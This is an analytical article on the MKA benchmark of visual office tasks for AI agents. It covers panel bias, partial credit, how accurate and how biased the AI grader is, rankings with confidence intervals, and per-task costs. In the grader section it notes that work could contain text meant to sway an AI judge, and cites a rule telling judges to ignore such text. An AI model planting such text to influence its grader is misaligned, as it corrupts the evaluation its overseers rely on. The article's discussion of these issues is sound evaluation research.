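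In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) proved a general version of this. When a benchmark keeps the questions that few panel models solve, and the same answers are used for both voting and scoring, a panel model's own vote cannot raise its score. Artificial Analysis may have scored fresh runs of Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. This would weaken the effect, because some of the original failures were bad luck, but it probably wouldn't remove it. Li found that panel models on a coding benchmark were still at a disadvantage when they answered the questions in a different prompt format.

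Nobody has published an estimate of the effect on MKA. The effect was not large enough to stop Sonnet 5.5 from ranking first in law and government. Overall WSR would be the safer measure for comparisons involving either panel model, but the launch article from Artificial Analysis reports only Climb-WSR.

The two Gemini models on the panel could also affect the scores of newer Gemini models. Singh and colleagues list this as a limitation, without saying which models it might favour. It is more likely to lower newer Gemini models' scores than to raise them, even though Google both helped create the benchmark and has models tested on it. If models from the same family share weaknesses, the climb group will contain more criteria that Gemini models typically fail than it would with only one Gemini model on the panel. Gemini 4 Carbon would then be more likely than its rivals to fail those criteria.

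Li also tested this and found that giving one family half the panel's seats put that family's other models at a small disadvantage, compared with a more varied panel. Gemini models likewise hold two of MKA's four seats. However, the effect could disappear or reverse if Google's engineers had worked on the exact weaknesses that the older Gemini models showed. Li's result suggests a slight bias against Gemini, but it comes from coding, so it is weak evidence about a new model on visual work.

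### Points for a right answer after a wrong reading

In the flooring example, the agent got the area wrong but still earned 4 points for recommending pallets. That recommendation depends on the area, so the agent arguably got it right by luck. DeepMind recorded dependencies like this in 190 of the 200 tasks but does not use them in the score. The grader judges each criterion separately, so an agent can fail one criterion and still earn points for another that depends on it.

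*WEAVE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, calls such points "phantom credit". It caps the credit for each step at the credit earned by that step's least complete prerequisite. Under that rule, the flooring agent would lose its 4 points for the pallets, which would lower its Overall WSR from 47% to 20% and its Climb-WSR from 33% to zero. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) raises the same problem for rubrics used to train AI models, where some criteria only make sense once the answer has met a more basic one.

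Singh and colleagues argue that a stricter rule would be brittle. With more than 70 criteria in a typical task, one missed detail or grading error could remove the points for everything that depends on it. They use the dependencies to write and check the rubrics, and keep them in the data so that researchers can calculate a stricter score.

This choice does limited harm because many criteria contain an exact answer. An agent with the wrong area will usually get the wrong number of boxes and the wrong total cost, and it will fail those criteria without any special rule. In a long chain of calculations, an agent can lose many points by misreading one dimension. The choice does more harm for criteria with only a few possible answers, such as which of two suppliers to use, because an agent can be right for the wrong reason.

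DeepMind has the marks and dependencies for all 200 tasks, so it could calculate how much the scores would change under a stricter rule, but Singh and colleagues do not report this. Outside researchers have only the rubrics for the ten public samples.

### No count of faultless work

Singh and colleagues also do not report the **all-pass rate**, the share of deliverables that pass every criterion, again because they think it would be brittle. Even an agent with a 99% chance of passing each of 71 criteria, independently of the others, would pass all of them only 49% of the time.

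Grading errors add to the problem with requiring a deliverable to pass every criterion. In DeepMind's comparison with human experts, the grader marked as failed about 2.1% of the criteria that the experts had passed. If such errors were independent, a perfect deliverable with 71 criteria would have only a 22% chance of passing them all. The errors probably cluster in certain deliverables, which would make the true chance higher, but an all-pass rate would still partly reflect grading errors.

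The objection to averaging is that a single error can make a deliverable unusable. The flooring company cannot send out a quote with the wrong area, however good the rest of it is. Artificial Analysis uses all-pass rates as the headline scores of several other tests, including GDP.pdf and Harvey LAB-AA. The legal rubrics in Harvey LAB-AA have between 44 and 90 criteria, so they are not much shorter than MKA's. Under an all-pass rate, a deliverable that misses one criterion scores the same as one that misses them all, so for Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis also reports how often an agent missed no more than one or two.

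A benchmark can also publish both kinds of score. *FinFIRST* (2026), a test of financial research, gives a weighted score and a strict pass rate, though its questions average fewer than six criteria each. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores for multi-stage professional projects and the share of results that reach a threshold. The best system passed half of the projects' subtasks at a threshold of 90 out of 100, which allows a few small mistakes.

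MKA's all-pass rate would probably be close to zero for every current model, since even the top model fails about 17 climb criteria in an average task. Allowing one or two misses would hardly raise it. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, has a pass rate that ignores optional criteria. MKA could similarly count only the criteria it labels primary, but an average task has about 67 of these, so this would be almost as strict as requiring every criterion.

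A pass rate for the weight-5 criteria alone looks more promising. An agent would have to pass only three or four criteria in an average task, so the rate would be far less brittle. It would also measure how often the agent got the most important things right, which isn't always clear from Climb-WSR.

### Runs that produce nothing

An agent that finishes without producing any output scores zero on every criterion of the task. Singh and colleagues score a model's refusal to do the work on safety grounds the same way. They repeat a run only if a temporary technical fault made it fail.

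Because a refusal scores zero, MKA measures a model's willingness to do a task as well as its ability. A client who receives nothing would probably agree with that score. For a model that averages 57%, each refusal lowers the headline score by a little under 0.3 points. Eight refusals would lower it by about 2.3 points, slightly more than the gap between first and second place in DeepMind's paper.

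Singh and colleagues do not say how many runs ended with nothing, but their regression scores show that each of the four models had at most eight such runs on the 180 tasks with regression criteria. An empty run scores zero on those criteria too, and the lowest average Regression-WSR among the models was 95.2%. The other 20 tasks, on which the older models tended to run out of context, have no regression criteria, so the number of empty runs on them cannot be limited in this way.

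## Can an AI grader be trusted to mark the work?

An AI agent gives every mark used to calculate an MKA score. Grading one model on the 200 tasks takes 14,284 pass-or-fail marks, so a leaderboard with a dozen models takes more than 170,000, far too many for experts to give by hand. DeepMind calls this grader the **autorater**, and Artificial Analysis calls it the agentic judge.

DeepMind found that the grader agreed with human experts on about 96% of criteria. That is easily good enough to tell strong work from weak work. Whether it is good enough to rank models two or three points apart depends on what kinds of mistakes the grader makes and which models' work it misgrades.

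### How the grader works

Like the agents it marks, the grader works in a fresh Stirrup environment each time and can run code and view images, but it has no web access. It receives the original task prompt, the rubric, and a folder containing only the agent's submitted files and closing message.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna marks the work, using medium reasoning effort for the public leaderboard. It works through the whole rubric in one session, then submits a verdict on every criterion. For each verdict, it must write its reasons before it decides, and list the files it checked.

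The grader works from the answers in the rubric and isn't given the input files, so it can't misread the floor plan as the agent might. But it depends entirely on the rubric. If the expert who wrote the flooring rubric got the area wrong, the grader would fail a correct quote.

The grader also can't catch an invented claim that no criterion covers. For example, a flooring quote could include a ten-year guarantee that the supplier never offered and lose no points. Artificial Analysis checks for invented claims separately in its legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA. One AI judge looks for claims that contradict the source documents or have no basis in them, and a second judge reviews each claim the first one flags. A single serious invention reduces the task's headline score to zero.

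### Why a simpler grader would misread the files

The grading prompt that Singh and colleagues published shows why a model would fail correct work if it marked a plain-text or page-image version of each deliverable, although either method would be easier.

Suppose an agent creates the flooring spreadsheet with a Python program and adds up the cost with a formula. A spreadsheet saved by Excel normally stores both the formula and its latest result, but a file made by a program may contain only the formula. Software that tries to read the result then gets nothing. An image of the page may not show the total either, because LibreOffice doesn't always calculate the formula when it converts the file. DeepMind therefore tells the grader to read the formula, or work out the value itself, before deciding that the total is missing.

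The prompt covers several other traps:

- A wide spreadsheet can run off the edge of a PDF page, so the grader also has to export each sheet as a simple data table.
- A common tool for reading Word files leaves text in tables, headers and text boxes out of its list of paragraphs. An answer in a table cell would seem to be absent.
- A tool for reading spreadsheets can report a cell as uncoloured when its colour comes from the document's theme.
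- Word files do not store a page count, and LibreOffice sometimes needs more pages than Word. The grader has to pass a document that comes out exactly one page too long.

Almost all of this advice is meant to stop the grader from failing good work, and DeepMind gives it much less help to avoid passing bad work.

MKA also doesn't warn its grader about deliverables containing text meant to influence the verdict. In Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis tells its judges to ignore any text in the work that is addressed to them or requests a different verdict. An MKA deliverable could contain such text too, although Singh and colleagues report no cases of it.

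### How often it agrees with experts

DeepMind tested the grader on 50 tasks from nine of the ten sectors, with one deliverable per task. Three experts marked each deliverable independently, without knowing which model had produced it. They could see the input files and wrote a reason for every verdict. The grader marked each deliverable three times.

The grader and the experts agreed 96.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 94.7% to 97.6%. The experts agreed with one another 99.8% of the time. The grader didn't have the input files that the experts had, so its agreement with them also suggests that the rubrics usually contain enough information to mark the work.

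Raw agreement can be flattering, because two graders who pass most things will often agree by luck. In this study, both the experts and the grader passed about 70% of the weighted criteria. Two graders who each passed 70% at random would agree about 58% of the time. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this by measuring how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the graders covered:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.962 − 0.576) ÷ (1 − 0.576) = 0.91

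A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.91 is very high.

All three experts gave the same verdict on 99.7% of criteria. If each had made a careless mistake on 1% of them, the three would have disagreed on about 3%, ten times as many as they did. Singh and colleagues attribute this agreement to objective criteria, such as values with stated tolerances. The agreement also makes the experts' marks a solid standard for judging the grader.

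DeepMind also found a correlation of 0.966 between the grader's and the experts' total scores for the 50 deliverables. The grader clearly gives better deliverables higher scores. But the correlation would be just as high if the grader added five points to every score, so it also matters whether its mistakes tend to raise or lower scores.

### What the mistakes do to a score

Taking the majority verdict of the experts as correct, the grader got 3.8% of criteria wrong, or about one in 26.

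| Mistake | Share of all criteria | How often it happens |
|---|---|---|
| False pass: the experts failed it, the grader passed it | 2.4% | 7.1% of what the experts failed |
| False fail: the experts passed it, the grader failed it | 1.4% | 2.1% of what the experts passed |

The grader is therefore more than three times as likely to pass faulty work as to fail correct work. According to Singh and colleagues, it gave many of the false passes because a right answer appeared somewhere in the work, even though the agent had settled on a different one. If the flooring quote used 57 square metres for its total but mentioned 62 in a note, the grader might accept the 62. False fails occurred mostly because the grader insisted on exact wording or structure, and some occurred because it read the code of interactive web pages without running them.

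These rates make it possible to estimate how far a score might be off. If a model truly deserves a share *p* of the points, the grader awards 97.9% of those points and 7.1% of the rest:

measured score = 0.979*p* + 0.071(1 − *p*) = 0.071 + 0.908*p*

| True score | Score from the grader |
|---|---|
| 25% | 29.8% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 55% | 57.0% |
| 75% | 75.2% |
| 100% | 97.9% |

If the same rates hold for the climb criteria, a published score of 57% would correspond to a true score of about 55%. The grader would also shrink the gaps between models by about 9%, so two models with true scores of 50% and 55% would come out only about 4.5 points apart. The published gap of 2.2 points between first and second place in DeepMind's paper would correspond to a true gap of about 2.4 points.

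Neither effect is large or changes the order of the models, as long as the grader makes mistakes at the same rate for all of them. The confidence interval for the false-pass rate is 3.6% to 11.4%, so a true score of 55% could appear as anything from about 55.5% to 59%.

### What the human study left out

DeepMind asked the experts to mark only criteria with weights of 3 to 5, which left out almost half of the criteria. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement may differ for minor formatting checks.

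They also removed some redundant passes from high-scoring deliverables, to keep a balance of passes and fails. This makes the 96.2% hard to apply to the leaderboard, because the grader makes more mistakes on bad work than on good work. In the study, the experts marked 34% of the criteria as failed. At the same error rates, the grader would mismark about 4.4% of all climb criteria for a model that fails 45% of them, and about 5.6% for a model that fails 70%.

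False fails are probably more common among the climb criteria than in the study, because the grader's repeated mistakes affected which criteria were counted as climb. This would offset some of the grader's leniency.

In DeepMind's comparison of four models, the grader marked each deliverable only once. Across 7,888 climb criteria, random mistakes would typically move a model's score by only about a quarter of a point if they were independent. Repeating the grading might not help much anyway. In the human study, using majority verdicts raised kappa only from 0.911 to 0.919, which suggests that the grader tends to make the same mistakes each time.

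Repeated mistakes matter more if they happen more often with one company's models. Suppose the grader wrongly passed 12% of one model's failures instead of 7.1%. If that model truly failed half of its climb criteria, it would gain about 2.5 points, more than the gap between first and second place. Singh and colleagues do not give error rates for each model.

### Does the grader favour OpenAI's models?

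AI judges often prefer their own answers, or answers from models made by the same company. DeepMind has its own models in the ranking, and it avoided the most obvious problem by choosing a judge from another company. Singh and colleagues see no sign that the judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, favours other OpenAI models, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models they tested.

The ranking can't show whether the grader favours GPT-6 Astra. If the model deserved 46% and the grader's favour added 4 points, it would score 50% and still finish last, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 53%.

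Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a real case of this in *Who Judges Matters*. They had four families of openly available models judge pairs of answers from one another. The judge from the weakest family, Yi, supported Yi's answers 50% of the time, while the other judges supported them only 42% of the time. Yi's judge had at first appeared unbiased because the answers were weak enough that, even with its bias, it supported them only about as often as everyone else's. Compared with the other judges, all four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

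For MKA, the equivalent test would be to have graders from several companies mark the same GPT-6 Astra deliverables. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) recommends another method, comparing a judge's scores with an independent standard. DeepMind already has the experts' marks to use as that standard, so it could check whether the grader was more lenient with GPT-6 Astra than the experts were. But if the 50 deliverables were split evenly between the four models, there would be only about a dozen from each, enough to reveal only a large bias.

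The closest evidence on pass-or-fail rubrics comes from *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), which used programming problems with automatic tests to establish the right verdicts. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass it by mistake if GPT-5 had written the program. So 96.2% agreement doesn't rule out favouritism on MKA, because a judge can be very accurate overall and still be badly biased in its few mistakes.

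The bias was much smaller in the other tests. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, GPT-5's ratio was about 1.5, which could be due to chance. On medical conversations, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges. MKA's grader may have less room for bias than the programming judges did, because it is given the expected answer and can check numbers with code.

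Hiding model names does little to stop AI judges from preferring their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank the answers with the models' names hidden. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.2 places out of eight. The two OpenAI judges were the most biased, at 2.9 and 2.2 places. Revealing the names reduced the average bias slightly, so the judges were probably responding to familiar style or reasoning.

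However, Ansari and colleagues got different results with rubric scores than with rankings. One of the OpenAI judges, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did, perhaps because it was strict with all answers. MKA's grader marks deliverables against criteria instead of ranking them, so the large effects seen in rankings may not apply to it.

GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra are different models, so studies of whether judges prefer models from their own family are also relevant. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models from their own families, even after accounting for quality, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some family preference among judges that can interpret images. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong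 family preference, and its comparisons between models changed little when the judge changed.

It therefore seems plausible that the grader somewhat favours OpenAI's models, but the size of the bias is unknown. If the grader were 50% more likely to excuse their faults, a model that truly failed half of its climb criteria would gain about 1.8 points. GPT-6 Astra would then be further behind than it appears, but the contest for first place wouldn't be affected, since neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor Gemini 4 Carbon comes from OpenAI.

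The public leaderboard is more exposed to bias because it includes four OpenAI models, one of which, GPT-6 Luna, is the grader and so marks its own work. All four look like good value in Artificial Analysis' comparison of score and cost, where a bias of a point or two in their favour could matter.

In several of its other tests, Artificial Analysis uses three judges from different companies to limit this kind of bias. It found "minimal bias" when it checked the panel for Harvey LAB-AA, but it still averages the three judges' scores. Pombal and colleagues found that panels reduce the bias but don't remove it. For MKA, a panel with Google and Anthropic judges would include models related to the two leaders, whereas the current grader is related to neither. A simpler check would be to have a second grader, from a company with no model near the top, mark the existing deliverables without rerunning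 the agents.

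## Which models do best, and what do they cost?

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on MKA, but its lead over Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is small enough to be due to chance, and it costs five to six times as much per task. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon has since come within a point of Claude Fable 5.2.

### The four models in DeepMind's paper

Singh and colleagues ran four models once on each of the 200 tasks. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, and the last four columns are averages per task.

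| Model | Climb-WSR | Overall WSR | Regression-WSR | Tokens | Turns | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 56.6% ±3.6 | 73.3% ±2.5 | 95.7% ±1.7 | 40.5 million | 129 | 83 | $35.28 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.3% ±3.2 | 71.9% ±2.2 | 96.4% ±0.9 | 7.1 million | 47 | 29 | $5.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.0% ±3.5 | 71.0% ±2.5 | 95.8% ±1.3 | 20.0 million | 91 | 34 | $10.29 |
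| GPT-6 Astra | 50.2% ±3.3 | 69.3% ±2.1 | 95.2% ±1.1 | 2.4 million | 29 | 19 | $6.03 |

The gaps between models are smaller on Overall WSR, which also counts the regression criteria. Rijo compares the two leaders on Overall WSR, at 73.3% and 71.9%, while the leaderboard uses Climb-WSR, so the two sources give different scores for the same models.

The models differ much more in how they work than in how well they score. GPT-6 Astra submits its work after an average of 29 turns, and Fable 5.2 after 129. Token counts differ even more because an agent rereads its growing record at every turn. Fable 5.2 took 2.8 times as many turns as Carbon but read 5.8 times as many tokens, averaging about 311,000 per turn to Carbon's 149,000.

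Using more tokens doesn't reliably lead to a higher score. Opus 5.5 used almost three times as many tokens as Carbon and scored 1.3 points lower. It also took twice as many turns, but finished only about five minutes after Carbon because each turn took about 22 seconds, compared with 37 to 39 for the other three models.

### How much of the ranking is luck?

A different set of 200 tasks would have given slightly different scores. To estimate by how much, Singh and colleagues used the **bootstrap**. They drew tasks at random from their 200, so that some came up more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the scores for each draw. The middle 95% of these scores form the confidence interval.

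The intervals in the table are a poor guide to whether one model beats another. Carbon's runs from 51.1% to 57.6% and GPT-6 Astra's from 47.0% to 53.5%, so they overlap, yet Carbon is clearly ahead. All the models did the same tasks, and a folder of blurry scans lowers everyone's score. Most of that shared difficulty disappears when one model's score on each task is subtracted from another's. Singh and colleagues therefore also calculated intervals for the gaps:

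| Comparison | Gap in Climb-WSR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 over Carbon | 2.2 points | −0.9 to +5.5 |
| Carbon over Opus 5.5 | 1.3 points | −1.7 to +4.4 |
| Carbon over GPT-6 Astra | 4.1 points | +1.0 to +7.1 |

The interval for Fable 5.2's lead over Carbon includes zero, so the results are compatible with Carbon being just as good or slightly better. The interval for Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra does not include zero, but it would have if Singh and colleagues had treated the two models' scores as unrelated, because the margin of error would have been about 4.6 points instead of 3.1.

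Fable 5.2 is probably better than Carbon, even though the two are statistically tied. If the bootstrap results roughly follow a bell curve, Fable 5.2 would beat Carbon in about 91% of the draws, which falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. DeepMind would need about 420 tasks like these, instead of 200, for a 2.2-point gap to meet that standard.

Singh and colleagues describe the top three models as statistically indistinguishable, but they don't report an interval for the 3.6-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. If it were as wide as the other intervals, it would start slightly above zero, so Fable 5.2 may well be ahead. GPT-6 Astra is behind Fable 5.2 and Carbon, but it trails Opus 5.5 by only 2.8 points, which is probably within the noise.

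Singh and colleagues also warn that each model ran only once per task, and that their intervals do not cover the variation between runs. This warning may be too strong, because luck that varies from task to task spreads out an agent's scores, which already widens the intervals. The intervals would still miss anything that affected a whole run, such as a fault in one company's service that week or a grader that was more lenient with one company's models.

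### The public leaderboard

The top models were in the same order when Artificial Analysis launched its leaderboard. The leaderboard labels models with their effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts. "Max" is the highest setting for the Claude models, and "high" was the highest for Carbon.

| Model | Effort | Climb-WSR | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Max | 57% | $31.97 |
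| Gemini 4 Neon (added later) | Not stated | 56% | Not stated |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 54% | $6.29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 53% | Not stated |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Not stated | About 47% to 50% | $1.11 |

The range for GPT-6.1 Sol is an estimate. Artificial Analysis puts the model within 10 points of the top score, and its cost comparison implies that Sol scored below GPT-6 Astra. Sol's score may slightly understate its ability because the model was on the reference panel.

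Gemini 4 Neon was added on 18 November. Artificial Analysis calls its 56% "on par with the leader". This is consistent with DeepMind's intervals, since a one-point gap on 200 tasks means very little. Neon's two-point lead over Carbon could also be due to chance, although Neon made small gains on other tests of office work and visual reasoning.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, a week after MKA. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers their results in science, coding, 3D design and robotics, but gives no MKA score for either. The next day, Artificial Analysis still named Fable 5.2 as the MKA leader. If Artificial Analysis had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by then, it scored no higher than 57%.

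The older GPT-6 Astra's score is therefore weak evidence of how well OpenAI's best model can do on MKA. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, overtaking both Carbon and Opus 5.5. A similar gain on MKA would put it at about 55%, level with the leading group, but the index mostly tests different skills.

Costs also depend on the effort setting. The $31.97 for Fable 5.2 is the price at its most expensive setting, and a lower setting might lose few points or none. On GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long documents, Neon scored 33.4% at high effort but only 28.0% at extra high, its top setting. On the Intelligence Index, Neon at high effort matched Carbon for less than half the cost per task.

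### Where the money goes

Most of an agent's input repeats earlier parts of the run. With **prompt caching**, the provider keeps a processed copy of those parts and charges less to reuse it. In DeepMind's runs, 93.7% to 97.7% of input tokens came from a cache, depending on the model.

Google discounts cached tokens by 95%. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Carbon at $4 per million new input tokens, $0.20 per million cached ones and $20 per million output tokens from 1 December 2026. Until 30 November, Google charged half as much for each. The table shows the cost of Carbon's average MKA task at both sets of prices, with 93.7% of the input from the cache.

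| Part of the bill | Tokens | Cost from 1 December | Cost until 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 6.48 million | $1.30 | $0.65 |
| New input | 0.44 million | $1.74 | $0.87 |
| Output | 0.13 million | $2.59 | $1.30 |
| Total | 7.05 million | $5.63 | $2.82 |

Without caching, the same task would cost about $30. Output makes up less than 2% of the tokens but 46% of the bill, so a model that writes a lot is expensive even if it reads efficiently.

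Fable 5.2 uses many input and output tokens, and they cost more than Carbon's. Franzen (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, calculated that Carbon's introductory prices were a quarter of Fable 5.2's standard prices, which puts Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Fable 5.2 generates about 379,000 output tokens on an average task, about three-quarters of them for reasoning. That output alone would cost about $15, nearly three times Carbon's total cost per task.

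Franzen also points out that a model with cheaper tokens can cost more to run, because it may need more of them. This was nearly the case with Carbon. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times Carbon's standard prices, but it used only about a third as many tokens and cost just 40 cents more to run. It would have cost less than Carbon if its discount on cached input had been as large, but its cached tokens cost $1.00 per million, five times as much as Carbon's.

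For this reason, token counts are a poor way to compare models from different companies. DeepMind's paper emphasises that Carbon used 5.7 times fewer tokens than Fable 5.2. But GPT-6 Astra used just over a third as many tokens as Carbon and would still have cost a customer slightly more.

### The cost-performance frontier

A model is on the **cost-performance frontier**, also called the Pareto frontier, if no other tested model both costs less and scores higher. A buyer who cares only about score and cost has no reason to choose a model off the frontier.

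In DeepMind's paper, Fable 5.2 and Carbon are both on the frontier, because no model scores higher than Fable 5.2 and none costs less than Carbon. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are off it because Carbon scores higher than either and costs less. Opus 5.5 scores only slightly lower than Carbon, but it costs 1.8 times as much, so it would be off the frontier even if their scores were equal.

Artificial Analysis tested more models and has more of them on its frontier. Below Fable 5.2 and Carbon, that frontier includes every OpenAI model in the launch results: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra, and the Sol and Terra versions of GPT-6.1. The others are Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

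GPT-6.1 Sol stands out on this list for its score relative to its cost. Fable 5.2 costs about 29 times as much per task and leads Sol by at most 10 points. Running all 200 tasks would cost about $220 with Sol, $1,260 with Carbon and $6,400 with Fable 5.2. Moving from Sol to Carbon adds $5.18 per task and probably four to seven points, or roughly $1 per point. Moving from Carbon to Fable 5.2 adds $25.68 per task and about two points, or more than $11 per point, and that two-point difference may not be real.

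Newer models have probably changed the frontier already. Neon's tokens cost 25% less than Carbon's at standard prices. If Neon uses as many tokens as Carbon on MKA, a task would cost about $4.70 by Artificial Analysis' accounting. On the Intelligence Index, Neon generated about 15% more tokens than Carbon but still cost 17% less. Either way, Neon would be cheaper and better than Carbon, which would drop off the frontier.

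OpenAI charges 20% less for new input and output with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra, and 60% less for cached input. If GPT-6.2 Astra used the same number of tokens as GPT-6 Astra, it would cost a little under $4 per MKA task, compared with $6.03 for GPT-6 Astra.

### Why the two publications disagree about cost

DeepMind's cost figure for Fable 5.2 is about 10% higher than Artificial Analysis' figure, and its cost figure for Carbon is about 10% lower, so Fable 5.2 costs 6.3 times as much as Carbon in DeepMind's paper and 5.1 times as much on the leaderboard. In its announcement, as quoted by Rijo, Google says Carbon completes tasks at "6x lower cost" than the top model, which is close to the ratio in DeepMind's paper.

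The most likely explanation for the gap in cost is that the two organisations treat caching differently. Singh and colleagues appear to use the share of cached tokens in their own runs. For its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis combines a model's token counts with live measurements of the provider's usual cache hit rate. If it does the same for MKA, small differences in that rate would be enough to explain the gap. Carbon's cost would rise from $5.63 to $6.29 if 91.2% of its input came from the cache instead of 93.7%. For Fable 5.2, which reads 40 million tokens per task, a rate about one percentage point higher would explain the whole gap.

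The costs could also differ because they come from different runs, since an agent doesn't take the same steps each time. But the top three models' scores match to the nearest point, which is more likely if both publications used the same runs and only calculated the costs differently.

Whatever the cause, the difference in Carbon's reported cost determines whether GPT-6 Astra is on the frontier. At $5.63, Carbon is cheaper than GPT-6 Astra ($6.03) and scores higher, which takes GPT-6 Astra off the frontier. GPT-6 Astra stays on it if Carbon costs $6.29, because it is then the cheaper model, though it still scores lower. Since a 66-cent difference in another model's cost can change the result, GPT-6 Astra's place on the frontier is weak evidence for or against it.

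### The end of Carbon's introductory price

Faisal (2026) reported in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* that Carbon's prices doubled on 1 December. The published comparisons already used the higher prices, so they do not need correcting. DeepMind's $5.63 matches the December prices exactly, although the paper came out three weeks before they took effect.

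Artificial Analysis almost certainly used the higher prices too, as it did for Carbon on the Intelligence Index. With DeepMind's token counts and the introductory prices, a cost of $6.29 would mean only about 67% of Carbon's input came from the cache, far below the rate in any of DeepMind's runs.

Google's "6x" claim understated Carbon's cost advantage when Google made it. In November, an average MKA task cost about $2.82 on Carbon and more than 12 times as much on Fable 5.2. That ratio has since halved.

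The price rise matters more for the choice between Carbon and its nearest rivals. In November, Carbon cost less than half as much per task as GPT-6 Astra, and its tokens were a third cheaper than Neon's. In December, the two models cost about the same per task, and Carbon's tokens were a third more expensive than Neon's. Customers can still get Carbon for $2 and $10 through Google's batch and flex tiers, which are meant for work that can wait. But an agent must wait for each reply before taking its next turn, so a 47-turn task could take very long on a slow tier.

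### Leaders by field of work

No model leads in all ten sectors, according to Artificial Analysis:

| Sector | Leader |
|---|---|
| Business | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Construction | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Education | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Engineering | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Finance | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Healthcare | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Law and government | Claude Sonnet 5.5, narrowly |
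| Logistics and mapping | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Science | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Software and data | Claude Fable 5.2 |

It would be tempting to pick Carbon for a hospital and Opus 5.5 for an architect's office. But each sector has only 20 tasks, and the margin of error grows as the number of tasks shrinks. For the comparison between Fable 5.2 and Carbon, it is about 3.2 points on all 200 tasks. On *n* tasks, if scores vary about as much as they do across the whole benchmark, it becomes:

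margin of error ≈ 3.2 × √(200 ÷ *n*)

For 20 tasks, that is 3.2 × √10, or about 10 points, so a sector leader would need to be about that far ahead of another model for the gap to stand out from noise. Leads that large would be surprising among models only a few points apart overall, and Artificial Analysis itself describes the lead in law and government as narrow.

Even without any specialisation, chance would produce a table much like this one. If Fable 5.2 were truly 2.2 points better than Carbon in every sector, Carbon would still score higher in about a third of them, because 20 tasks are too few to show such a small difference reliably. With a dozen models, others would beat the best one in even more sectors.

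Some models may still be better suited to particular fields. Carbon's lead in healthcare, for example, could come from training on more medical images. The leaderboard can't separate that from luck, so a hospital would learn more by trying two or three of the top models on its own files.

### Leaders by file type

The results by type of deliverable have the same problem, though it is less severe for the common formats. The task counts below come from DeepMind's paper, which also lists eight tasks that ask for interactive web pages.

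| Deliverable | Tasks | Leader | Gap needed to stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | 45 | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 7 points |
| Word document | 42 | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 7 points |
| Presentation | 34 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | About 8 points |
| Spreadsheet | 32 | Claude Fable 5.2, narrowly | About 8 points |
| Text | 30 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | About 8 points |
| Image | 9 | Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon | About 15 points |

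Artificial Analysis notes that performance varies less between file types than between sectors. Chance would produce the same pattern, because most file types have more tasks than a sector does, so their averages are steadier.

The strangest result is that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 leads on text. In Franzen's price list, its tokens cost about a fiftieth as much as Fable 5.2's at off-peak hours. It could be unusually good at written answers, but since it leads nowhere else, it is at least as likely that it got lucky on a set of 30 tasks.

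The 72 tasks that call for Word documents or text files also had the lowest top scores, with no model above 52%. These scores don't show that the file format made the tasks hard. A legal review might be difficult because of the leases and contracts in the folder, whether the agent submits it as a Word document or a PDF.

Image results are the least reliable because they come from only nine tasks. A Gemini model that normally scores 54% would lose 6 points from its average if it failed to submit one picture.

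## Does the test really need sight?

DeepMind built MKA on the claim that agents need the information in its pictures to do the tasks. Artificial Analysis says the visual files are "genuinely required to complete the task". Singh and colleagues tested how much sight matters by removing Gemini 4 Carbon's image viewer. Its score fell by about 6 points, far too much to be chance, but it kept almost nine-tenths of its original score. Some tasks clearly need sight, but a model that programs well can get surprisingly far on others without it.

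### The experiment

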